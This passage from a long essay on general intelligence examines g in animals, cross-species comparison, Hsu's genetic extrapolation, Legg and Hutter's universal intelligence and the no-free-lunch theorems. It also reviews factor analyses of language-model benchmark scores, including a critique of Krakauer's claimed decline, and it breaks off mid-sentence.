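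A fearful mouse might do badly on every test, so researchers have also checked whether temperament explains g in mice. In 43 mice, differences in activity, senses, movement and fear did not explain the general factor. Mice that explored more had higher scores, but drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their test scores. In another experiment, researchers gave 29 mice extensive training in working memory, and their g rose, mostly because their attention improved. Training in humans has rarely had such broad effects. The mouse experiment was too small to show whether scores rose in proportion to each test's loading on g, which would be evidence of a common cause.

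The results from other animals are less consistent:

- In 30 rhesus macaques, one component captured 48 per cent of the variance on six tasks and declined with age.
- Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, tested 22 cotton-top tamarins on 11 tasks and found a general factor.
- In 68 border collies, a general factor accounted for 17 per cent of the variance.
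- In 99 chimpanzees, William Hopkins and colleagues found a general factor with a heritability of 53 per cent, and retests of 86 of them two years later gave similar results.
- An earlier study of 106 chimpanzees found no single factor. The same tasks did not produce one in 105 human two-year-olds either, so the fault may lie with the tasks or the analysis.

Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) have even reported *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, though it concerns learning and not flight.

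If several species each have a general factor, it need not be the same property in all of them. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks influences single* raises the possibility that animals mostly solve test problems by learning associations, while people are more likely to look for rules. A mouse that forms associations quickly and a person who finds rules quickly would both score high on their own species' g. Some researchers are cautious about calling the factor intelligence. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treats the common factor in its dogs as only a statistical construct until further tests validate it.

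### Do cleverer species do better at everything?

Burkart and colleagues use a capital G for a general factor that describes differences between species. To find it, researchers give each species one score on each ability and check whether the same species score highest on all of them. One study collected reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. A single factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variance, and species with larger brains tended to score higher on it. Another study combined laboratory experiments on 24 groups of primates. A single ordering, with the great apes at the top, correctly predicted 85 per cent of the rankings.

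These figures are higher than those within species, partly because the species are so varied. Apes, monkeys and lemurs cover a much wider range than 20 closely related monkeys, and a wider range gives a larger first component.

Correlations between species also need not match those within a species. Larger mammal species tend to live longer, as elephants do compared with mice, but large dogs tend to die younger than small ones. The differences between elephants and mice have different causes from the differences between dogs. Similarly, brain size might explain why apes outperform lemurs on every task, even if luck, health and upbringing explained most of the differences between individual apes.

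G can exist without g. Suppose that one species has only skill A, a second has A and B, and a third has A, B and C, with no differences between members of a species. The species then fall into a clear order, although the three skills are separate and no general ability exists. Burkart and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would not explain why G correlates with brain size. They think studies that find G but no g probably tested too few animals. The opposite, g without G, can arise when species are at a similar general level but have different specialities. For instance, chimpanzees and orangutans extract more of their food from hiding places than bonobos and gorillas do, which may help them on tasks with objects but not on other tasks.

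*A Modular Mind?* analysed 99 individual apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks and found neither g nor G. Burkart and colleagues reply that chance affects individual scores more than species averages, and that most of these species have similar G scores.

Their critics object to inferring a mental ability from correlations at all. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make much the same objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and are also uneasy about ranking species by cognitive ability. The objection to inferring an ability from correlations applies to animals for the same reasons as to people. The link with brain size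 gives G some support beyond the correlations themselves, but a bigger brain could improve many separate systems at once.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but the children did better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Human adults are far ahead of chimpanzees on both kinds of task, so part of the general human lead may come from an ability to learn from other people, which then improves other abilities. Burkart and colleagues favour a broad version of this idea to explain how general intelligence evolved. If the lead does begin in one area and spread, we could not tell from the g of adult humans where it began.

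### How far could human genes go?

The physicist Stephen Hsu instead extrapolates from differences between humans. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he argues that intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants whose small effects mostly add up. Nobody has all the favourable variants, so he infers that a person who did would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

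A simplified version of Hsu's model has 10,000 places in the genome that affect ability. At each place, 90 per cent of people have a common version and 10 per cent have a rarer one that lowers ability by a small fixed amount.

- The average person has 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 of the harmful versions.
- The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so someone with 970 is one standard deviation above average.
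- Someone with none would be 1,000 / 30, or about 33, standard deviations above average.

Extending the IQ scale in a straight line would give this person an IQ of about 600. In Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu gives a higher maximum of roughly 100 standard deviations, or an IQ of more than 1,000. He gets this by taking the square root of 10,000 and ignoring how common the variants are, which is right only if the two versions at each place are equally common. His data suggested that the rarer versions have frequencies of 10 to 20 per cent, which would put the maximum between 33 and 50 standard deviations.

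The figure of 10,000 variants is uncertain because the random fluctuations in Hsu's data were larger than the signal. But the argument would hold with only 1,000 variants, since the maximum would still be 10.5 standard deviations, well above the 6.3 of the highest-ranked person alive.

Hsu's best evidence that the effects add up comes from relatives who grew up apart. The IQs of identical twins correlate at 0.77. Those of full siblings, who share about half as much of their genetic variation, correlate at 0.38, almost exactly half the twins' figure. *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (2026), a study of twins, partially supports this. Additive effects accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in fluid intelligence, but some cognitive traits showed signs of dominance, where two copies of a variant do not have twice the effect of one, or of interactions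 between variants.

Selective breeding can change a trait a great deal. After more than a hundred generations of selection for high oil content in one strain of maize and low oil content in another, the strains differed by 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens. Hsu thinks no wild chicken has ever laid as many eggs as a modern farm hen.

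Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) ridicules the idea of turning every genetic "knob" up to its maximum, and complains that Hsu has no idea what an IQ of 1,000 means. Hsu largely concedes the second point, writing that IQ scores may have no meaning in that range. The number does have a definite basis in his model, because it counts favourable genetic variants instead of ranking people, but what a mind with those variants could do remains unknown.

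The extrapolation is the weaker part of the argument. In the simplified model, practically everyone alive has between 800 and 1,200 of the harmful versions. Studies of living people can show that the effects add up within that range, but not what happens at zero. Hsu argues that interactions between rare variants hardly matter because few people have any particular pair of them. This explains why differences between people look additive even if the underlying biology is not, but it is also a reason to distrust a linear extrapolation far beyond the data. Hsu estimates that height depends on about as many variants as intelligence. A man 33 standard deviations above average in height would be about four metres tall, and his heart and bones would need changes that no study of ordinary height could identify. Maize breeders could check each generation and discard plants that failed, but someone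 who edited 1,000 variants at once could not test the changes in stages.

Even so, Hsu makes a reasonable case that present human ability is not close to a biological limit. Ten standard deviations of improvement would be enough for that, and his argument doesn't depend on g having a single cause, since Thomson's independent bonds also allow scores far above the human range. But the method cannot find improvements outside existing human variation. By Hsu's figures, two people differ at about one place in a thousand in their DNA, while humans and chimpanzees differ at about one in a hundred. Most of the changes that separate us from chimpanzees are therefore the same in everyone, and no study of why some people score higher than others can detect them.

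## Can one number rank every possible mind?

IQ scores and Hsu's counts of genetic variants are both based on differences between people, so neither can be used to compare a person with a mind built on other principles. Some computer scientists have tried to define intelligence without a human reference group. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They reviewed dozens of definitions, concluded that most amount to the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and turned this idea into a formula.

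### A score across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program, or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. After each action it returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1.
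- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V also lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
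- Σ adds up the results for every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the final score.

In one of their environments, the agent chooses "up" or "down" in each round and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from the previous one. The rewards halve from round to round, which keeps the total within the limit. An agent that always alternates earns every reward, and one that chooses at random earns about half the total. This environment has a large weight because its program is short. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

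There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Simple environments reward agents that make this kind of guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

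The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. A basic learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, and one that also remembers the previous round scores higher still, because it can learn patterns such as alternating between actions. Deep Blue ranks below the basic learner because it plays only chess, which is one fairly complex environment among a great many. Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would rank, but they suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

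Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment, so it is a definition rather than a test, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. More seriously, environments of up to 100 bits determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out. The difference between a competent physicist and a great one probably shows up only in complicated environments, so it would hardly change the score.

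### Does the scale have a top?

Legg and Hutter describe an ideal agent, AIXI, with the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can in principle come as close to its score as we like.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter discusses whether intelligence could increase without limit. It could not in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, because the game has a perfect strategy. Chess also has one, but finding it would take far more computation than anyone can do, so programs could keep getting closer without reaching it. Suppose we score a program's intelligence, I, so that perfect play is 1, and successive versions score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. If we use 1/(1 − I) instead, the same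 versions score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the scale has no upper limit, although it ranks them in the same order.

Claims that intelligence will "explode" therefore mean little without a choice of units. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since a step from 0.998 to 0.999 seems like a small improvement. He adds that a small lead near the top might still decide who wins, as a split second does in a race. A limit on Υ therefore need not limit one mind's practical advantage over another. He doubts that humans are close to the top but cannot rule it out.

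### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, much as the length of a book depends on the language. Any universal computer can run programs written for another if we add a translator, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of the translator. A few extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a long program, but ten bits change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024. Suppose one agent is perfect at game P and useless at game Q, and another is the reverse. If P takes 10 bits and Q takes 20, P counts for about a thousand times as much as Q, and the first agent looks far more intelligent. On a machine where P takes 20 bits and Q takes 10, the second agent does.

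Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They construct an environment that permanently gives no reward to agents whose first action is the one AIXI would choose, and full reward to all other agents. Then they choose a reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99.9 per cent of the weight. AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. A similar method can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, close to the maximum score. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

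These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that changing the machine can change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. They may be right, though nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. We could require short translators to and from a standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard. The 2015 result shows that mathematics alone doesn't determine which machine to use, not that sensible choices give wildly different rankings.

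### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Some critics go further and argue that no general intelligence can exist because every method of solving problems is equally good on average. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began to publish in the 1990s.

Suppose there are three closed boxes, each containing either one coin or nothing, so there are eight possible arrangements. A player opens two boxes and wants to find as many coins as possible. Every strategy finds an average of one coin across the eight arrangements. This is true even if the player uses the contents of the first box to choose the second, because whatever the first box contains, each of the others has a coin in half of the remaining arrangements.

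The theorem for search problems, as Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, presents it, extends this to any finite number of boxes and any finite set of possible contents. For any two search methods A and B that never open the same box twice,

Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B)

Here f is one arrangement of the contents, m is the number of boxes the method opens, Φ is any measure of success that depends on what it finds, and E is the expected value. The sum runs over all possible arrangements, each counted once. A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. Averaged over all possible ways of sorting things into two classes, every learner correctly classifies 50 per cent of the cases it hasn't yet seen.

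So no mind can do better than another, or even better than random guessing, when we average over all possible problems with equal weight. But almost all of those problems are pure noise. In the example with the boxes, finding a coin in one box doesn't help predict what is in the next. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a more precise result: all methods tie on a set of equally likely problems if and only if every reshuffling of a problem in the set is also in the set. They think the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. For example, if there are always two coins in neighbouring boxes, only two arrangements are possible. Opening the middle box and then one of the others finds 1.5 coins on average, while opening the two end boxes finds only one.

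The real world is more like the boxes with neighbouring coins. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, showed that real data sets can be compressed a great deal, while random ones almost never can. They also trained neural networks designed for image recognition on tables of data, such as airline delays, rearranged as pictures. The networks learned these too, although the tables had no spatial structure, so a preference for simple patterns seems to help in very different fields. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it absurd to assume that structured and random worlds are equally likely.

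Wolpert accepts that the theorem doesn't apply directly to a structured world, but warns that knowing the world has structure isn't enough to work out which method is better. How well a method does depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. Scientists normally trust the method that has made the best predictions so far. Someone who always chose the method with the worst record would do equally well on average over all possible worlds. We prefer the normal practice only because we assume something about the world we are in. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, rests on the same kind of assumption.

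Legg and Hutter can therefore answer the objection because their weights are unequal, but their answer only works if the weights are reasonable. The no-free-lunch theorem allows a machine to outperform people at everything people care about, but it rules out a ranking that treats all possible problems alike. Anyone who wants to rank minds must first decide which problems matter.

### Learning efficiency instead of skill

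The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that total performance across tasks is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can make a program skilled at almost any task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

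Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for the system's prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has already met. If two systems start with the same knowledge and have the same amount of practice at tasks that nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He designed a set of abstract puzzles, ARC, to measure this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

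Chollet's definition can rank minds differently from Legg and Hutter's. A child, for example, may learn faster than an adult but can do much less. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) favors the faster learner, noting that people are more likely to call a child gifted for learning quickly than for knowing many facts. But a machine that outdid people at everything after a million times as much practice as a person needs would count as a superintelligence on Bostrom's definition and might score poorly on Chollet's.

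Chollet explicitly rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and offers no universal scale of his own. Efficiency depends on the range of tasks, and he considers the value of one range over another entirely subjective. Human intelligence is quite specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Since no range is neutral, Chollet recommends measuring AI on tasks that humans can do.

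### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against any single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that no choice of tasks and weights could be the right one. They argue against what they call the linear model, the view that we can rank all intelligent beings at least roughly from less to more intelligent. They understand intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and a system can be very good with some and hopeless with others.

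To get a single number, someone would have to divide all thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure the system on each and choose a formula for combining the results. The formula might add the scores or penalise a severe weakness. Each step has several reasonable options. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

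Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider two ways to decide what the number should measure. The first is to use humans as the standard. But people keep changing what counts as human-level intelligence, as they did when computers mastered chess, and it isn't clear why the standard should be humans rather than apes. Humans also cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea. The second is to find a real property that underlies performance in every field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of intelligence, but they see no reason to think that it uses the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. Performance on IQ tests may correlate with wider abilities in one species but not in others.

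Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest asking how familiar an intelligence is instead. A familiar intelligence resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it works inside. A strange intelligence combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we don't expect. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, and AI is the strangest of all. Image-recognition programs, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see. One study found that the programs were responding consistently to features people can't detect, though some researchers conclude from such mistakes that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. So we can infer little about a system's other abilities from one absurd error or one excellent score on an IQ test.

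Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument works well against exact scores and any supposedly neutral scale, but less well against rough comparisons. Different reasonable ways of weighting abilities can still agree about some pairs of minds, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. They also expect that people will probably keep some advantages over AI as long as the two have different architectures. That prediction doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions, because one system could still lead on all of them.

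### Comparisons that need no weights

Suppose that we test three systems on mathematics, conversation and memory, with these results:

| System | Mathematics | Conversation | Memory | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 66.7 | 74.0 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 65 | 68.3 | 65.5 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 75 | 85.0 | 87.0 |

B is ahead of A if we weight the scores equally, but behind if the weights favour mathematics. Even with equal weights, the result depends on the units. If we square every score before adding, A gets 14,600 and B gets 14,225. So the scores don't determine which is more intelligent overall.

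C, by contrast, ranks above both A and B with any positive weights, because it leads A by 5, 45 and 5 points and B by 35, 5 and 10. Squaring the scores doesn't change this. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at some. Dominance gives a partial ordering, in which C ranks above A and B, but A and B are not ranked against each other. Scoring each system with a single number always imposes an order on A and B. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out in *On the Measure of a Model* that a single number can also hide a difference, because two systems can have the same average when one fails only at trivial tasks and the other fails only at the hardest.

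Dominance is more common when abilities correlate more strongly. If we compare two random systems on ten unrelated abilities, the chance that one beats the other on all ten is 1 in 512. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5 and the scores follow bell curves, the chance rises to 2 in 11. A strong general factor, whatever its cause, therefore makes minds easier to rank and the choice of weights less important.

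Somebody still has to choose the list of abilities used to judge dominance. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other if the list includes every computable environment. Whenever two agents would act differently, there is an environment that leads both to that point and then forever rewards only the weaker one's choice. Even C would lose to A there. But such an environment is of interest only as a counterexample, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes it by covering only "domains of interest". Choosing the list is also a smaller decision than choosing the weights, because people who disagree about whether mathematics matters more than conversation can still agree to include both.

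## Do AI models' test scores vary along one dimension?

AI models have a strong general factor too, at least on the tests that researchers usually give them. Researchers find it with the same mathematics they use for people, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a mental test. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Most of the models are large language models, which learn to predict the next word in huge collections of text and can then answer questions, solve problems and write programs.

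AI models are an odd population to study, though, because companies build each model to beat earlier ones, often on the same benchmarks that researchers later analyse. The population also changes within months, so a pattern among 2023 models may not hold for 2026 models.

### How large is the factor?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study, applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. One of the researchers, Andrew Conway, had helped to develop process overlap theory. The team concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic", and described three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together these accounted for 82 per cent of the variance, although the factor model fitted poorly, as the team had expected with so few language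 models.

The three factors are compatible with a strong general factor. The tasks had a mean correlation of 0.56, so by the formula for the variance share, an equally weighted total would capture about 58 per cent of the variance. As with Thurstone's axes, the same correlations can support either three related factors or a general factor with smaller ones beneath it.

Later studies mostly chose the second description. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found a very large general factor, but most of its tests were sections of a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a smaller factor with a more varied set of tests. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it "achievement" because it looked more like acquired knowledge than skill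 at unfamiliar problems. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used base models, which have not been tuned to follow instructions.

More recent work has found much the same. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed ten widely used benchmarks and found that all ten loaded above 0.76 on a single factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in six domains and found one dominant factor.

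| Study | Models | Tests | Variance captured by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |

These shares are higher than the 40 to 60 per cent typical of human tests, but the models differ from each other much more than the people in those tests do, which makes the first component larger. The models in Ilić's sample had between 1 million and 180 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training.

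The shares also depend on which tests researchers include. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests of human cognition and gave them to ten recent models. The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, a set of abstract puzzles presented as images, correlated with that average at only 0.09. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a factor found in ten popular benchmarks does not necessarily extend to a task unlike them.

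The *ADELE technical blog* makes this objection more generally, attributing disagreements about the number of factors to changing sets of models and to test batteries that cover too few kinds of task. It also argues that models can't have only one to three underlying capabilities if their abilities are as uneven as people report. This second argument doesn't follow, because unevenness that all the models share, such as being excellent at law and very bad at reading maps, doesn't affect the factors.

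### One scale for models and benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines scores on 39 benchmarks into one number for each model. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises with its capability, from close to the minimum when the model is far below the benchmark's difficulty to nearly full marks when it is far above. The method estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so we can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' results link the tests they did take.

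The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Unlike IQ, the index is not based on ranks and has no maximum, so it can show how far ahead a model is. But its values depend on the choice of benchmarks, and a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

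Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the scores behind the index to see what a single number leaves out. The first component captured about half the variance, with fairly similar positive weights on the main benchmarks. A second component was only just distinguishable from chance. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the results of similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

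Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers who raise it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. It finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, since they would have less reason to buy separate data on each industry if one ability governed everything.

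### Did the general factor rise and fall?

Krakauer looked at how the factor has changed over time. He collected the scores of 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 models had results on all five of his main ones:

- MMLU, the multiple-choice exam
- GSM8K, school arithmetic problems
- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
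- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions

The first component captured 90 per cent of the variance in these five. Its weights were all between 0.44 and 0.46, so it was practically a plain average.

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone would produce a large first component. To remove this trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After the correction, all ten correlations were still positive, with a mean of 0.71, and the first component captured 77 per cent of the remaining variance. So a model that scored higher in mathematics than its release date predicted usually did so in programming too.

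Krakauer also shuffled the scores on each benchmark among the models 10,000 times to see how large a component chance could produce. The first component of the real scores was clearly larger than that in every sample he could test, while the second never was. This is good evidence for one large factor that doesn't come only from progress over time. But correcting for the date doesn't remove the effect of size, such as the differences between Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

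He then divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Variance captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor was strongest when every company was improving its models in the same way, by making them larger and using more data. He thinks it weakened as companies began to specialise, for example in "reasoning" models, which work through many steps before answering. He expects AI to develop into a collection of diverse abilities rather than a single general intelligence.

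The figure of 64 per cent can't support this because it comes from only four models, and with so few, scores on some benchmarks will correlate by chance. If four models took four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would capture about 60 per cent of the variance on average. Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period, which is impossible if the first component captures 64 per cent. The eigenvalues for four tests add up to 4, so the first would be 2.56, leaving 1.44 for the other three combined. He acknowledges that there are too few models to confirm a second factor.

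The earlier decline is based on more data. On all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third. Krakauer attributes this to real differences between the companies' designs, since each period leaves little time for a trend to develop. But the second period lasted thirteen months and the third only six. He estimates that scores were rising by 9 to 34 percentage points a year, so we would expect the models in the longer period to differ more in overall level.

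Testing a narrower range of models lowers the first component's share of the variance, even if the models are no more specialised. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part with a variance of 7 and a specific part with a variance of 1. Any two tests correlate at 7/8, or 0.875, and the first component of five tests captures 90 per cent of the variance. If we select models whose general levels are closer together, so that the general variance falls to 2.5 while the specific variance stays at 1, the correlation falls to 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, and the first component's share falls to 77 per cent.

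### Why the leftover correlations are negative

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is the correlations that remain between the five benchmarks after removing the first component. Seven of the ten were negative, and the mean was −0.24. He infers that, at a given general level, models gain one ability at the expense of another.

However, the mean has to be about that low because of how the first component is removed. When the weights are nearly equal, removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its standardised scores. A model with scores of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 has an average of 1.0, which leaves 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. These leftovers always add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on some benchmarks must be below it on others.

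Suppose there are K benchmarks, the leftovers on each have a variance of v, and the average covariance between two of them is c. The sum of the leftovers is zero for every model, so its variance is zero too. That variance consists of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

0 = Kv + K(K − 1)c

Dividing by K and rearranging gives c = −v / (K − 1). The mean correlation is c/v, or

−1 / (K − 1).

For five benchmarks this is −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. We would get the same mean from models whose specific strengths were independent, with no trade-offs between them.

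The individual correlations are more informative than their mean. The leftovers for MATH and GPQA correlated at +0.59, those for GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, and those for GSM8K and GPQA at −0.80. Krakauer sees two clusters, one of reasoning tasks (MATH and GPQA) and one of routine execution (GSM8K and HumanEval). The clusters might reflect real specialisation, but the first pair is also much harder than the second, and differences in difficulty alone can create clusters.

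For example, suppose one ability determines every score. A weak, a middling and a strong model might get 40, 85 and 95 on an easy test but 5, 20 and 80 on a hard one. After we standardise the scores and subtract each model's average, the middling model looks relatively good at the easy test, and the other two at the hard one. With several tests of each kind, the easy tests would form one cluster and the hard tests another.

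Adding DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, to the sample turns the first component's direction by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer considers this change in the weights his most important result, but the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the old and new weights would rank the models almost identically. Overall, his data support the existence of one large factor much better than they support its decline.

### Shared ancestors, shared data and shared targets

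The sample of models, like release date, is a reason to be careful with these correlations. Epoch AI, which reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, warns that few models have scores on any given pair and that the models are not a random selection. Many models are also copies of one another in part. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and found that many were modified copies or mixtures of a few original models. Treating them all as independent makes the results look more certain than they are and gives the most copied models extra influence on the factors.

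Hardy and colleagues found that differences between submitters accounted for about 9 per cent of the variance in models' scores, twice as much as differences in architecture. They still found a strong general factor, along with a smaller factor for each benchmark. But when they ranked the models by their estimated general factor, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 per cent remained in the top 1 per cent. The two rankings agreed fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.86, so a single number is more reliable for separating good models from bad ones than for choosing the best.

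Most language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that learns more from this text will probably know more law and more chemistry, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. And since companies compete on the same well-known benchmarks, they may improve many separate abilities between one release and the next, as in Epoch AI's contingent world.

The improvements are real even if they come from shared data and shared targets. But because shared data and targets could also explain the correlations, the correlations alone don't show that improving one ability would improve another. To find out, researchers have to change the models and measure what happens to each ability.

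### Is training compute a common cause?

Nobody can raise a person's g at will and see which scores change, but AI developers can do something similar. They can train a second model with the same recipe and more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of words or word fragments in the training text).

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion word fragments takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. If two models are trained the same way, the difference in their scores should be due to the larger model's extra parameters and training text.

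Ruan and colleagues did not train any models themselves, but they compared models within families, whose members come from the same developer and have similar recipes but different sizes. In each family, the score on the first component followed a simple rule:

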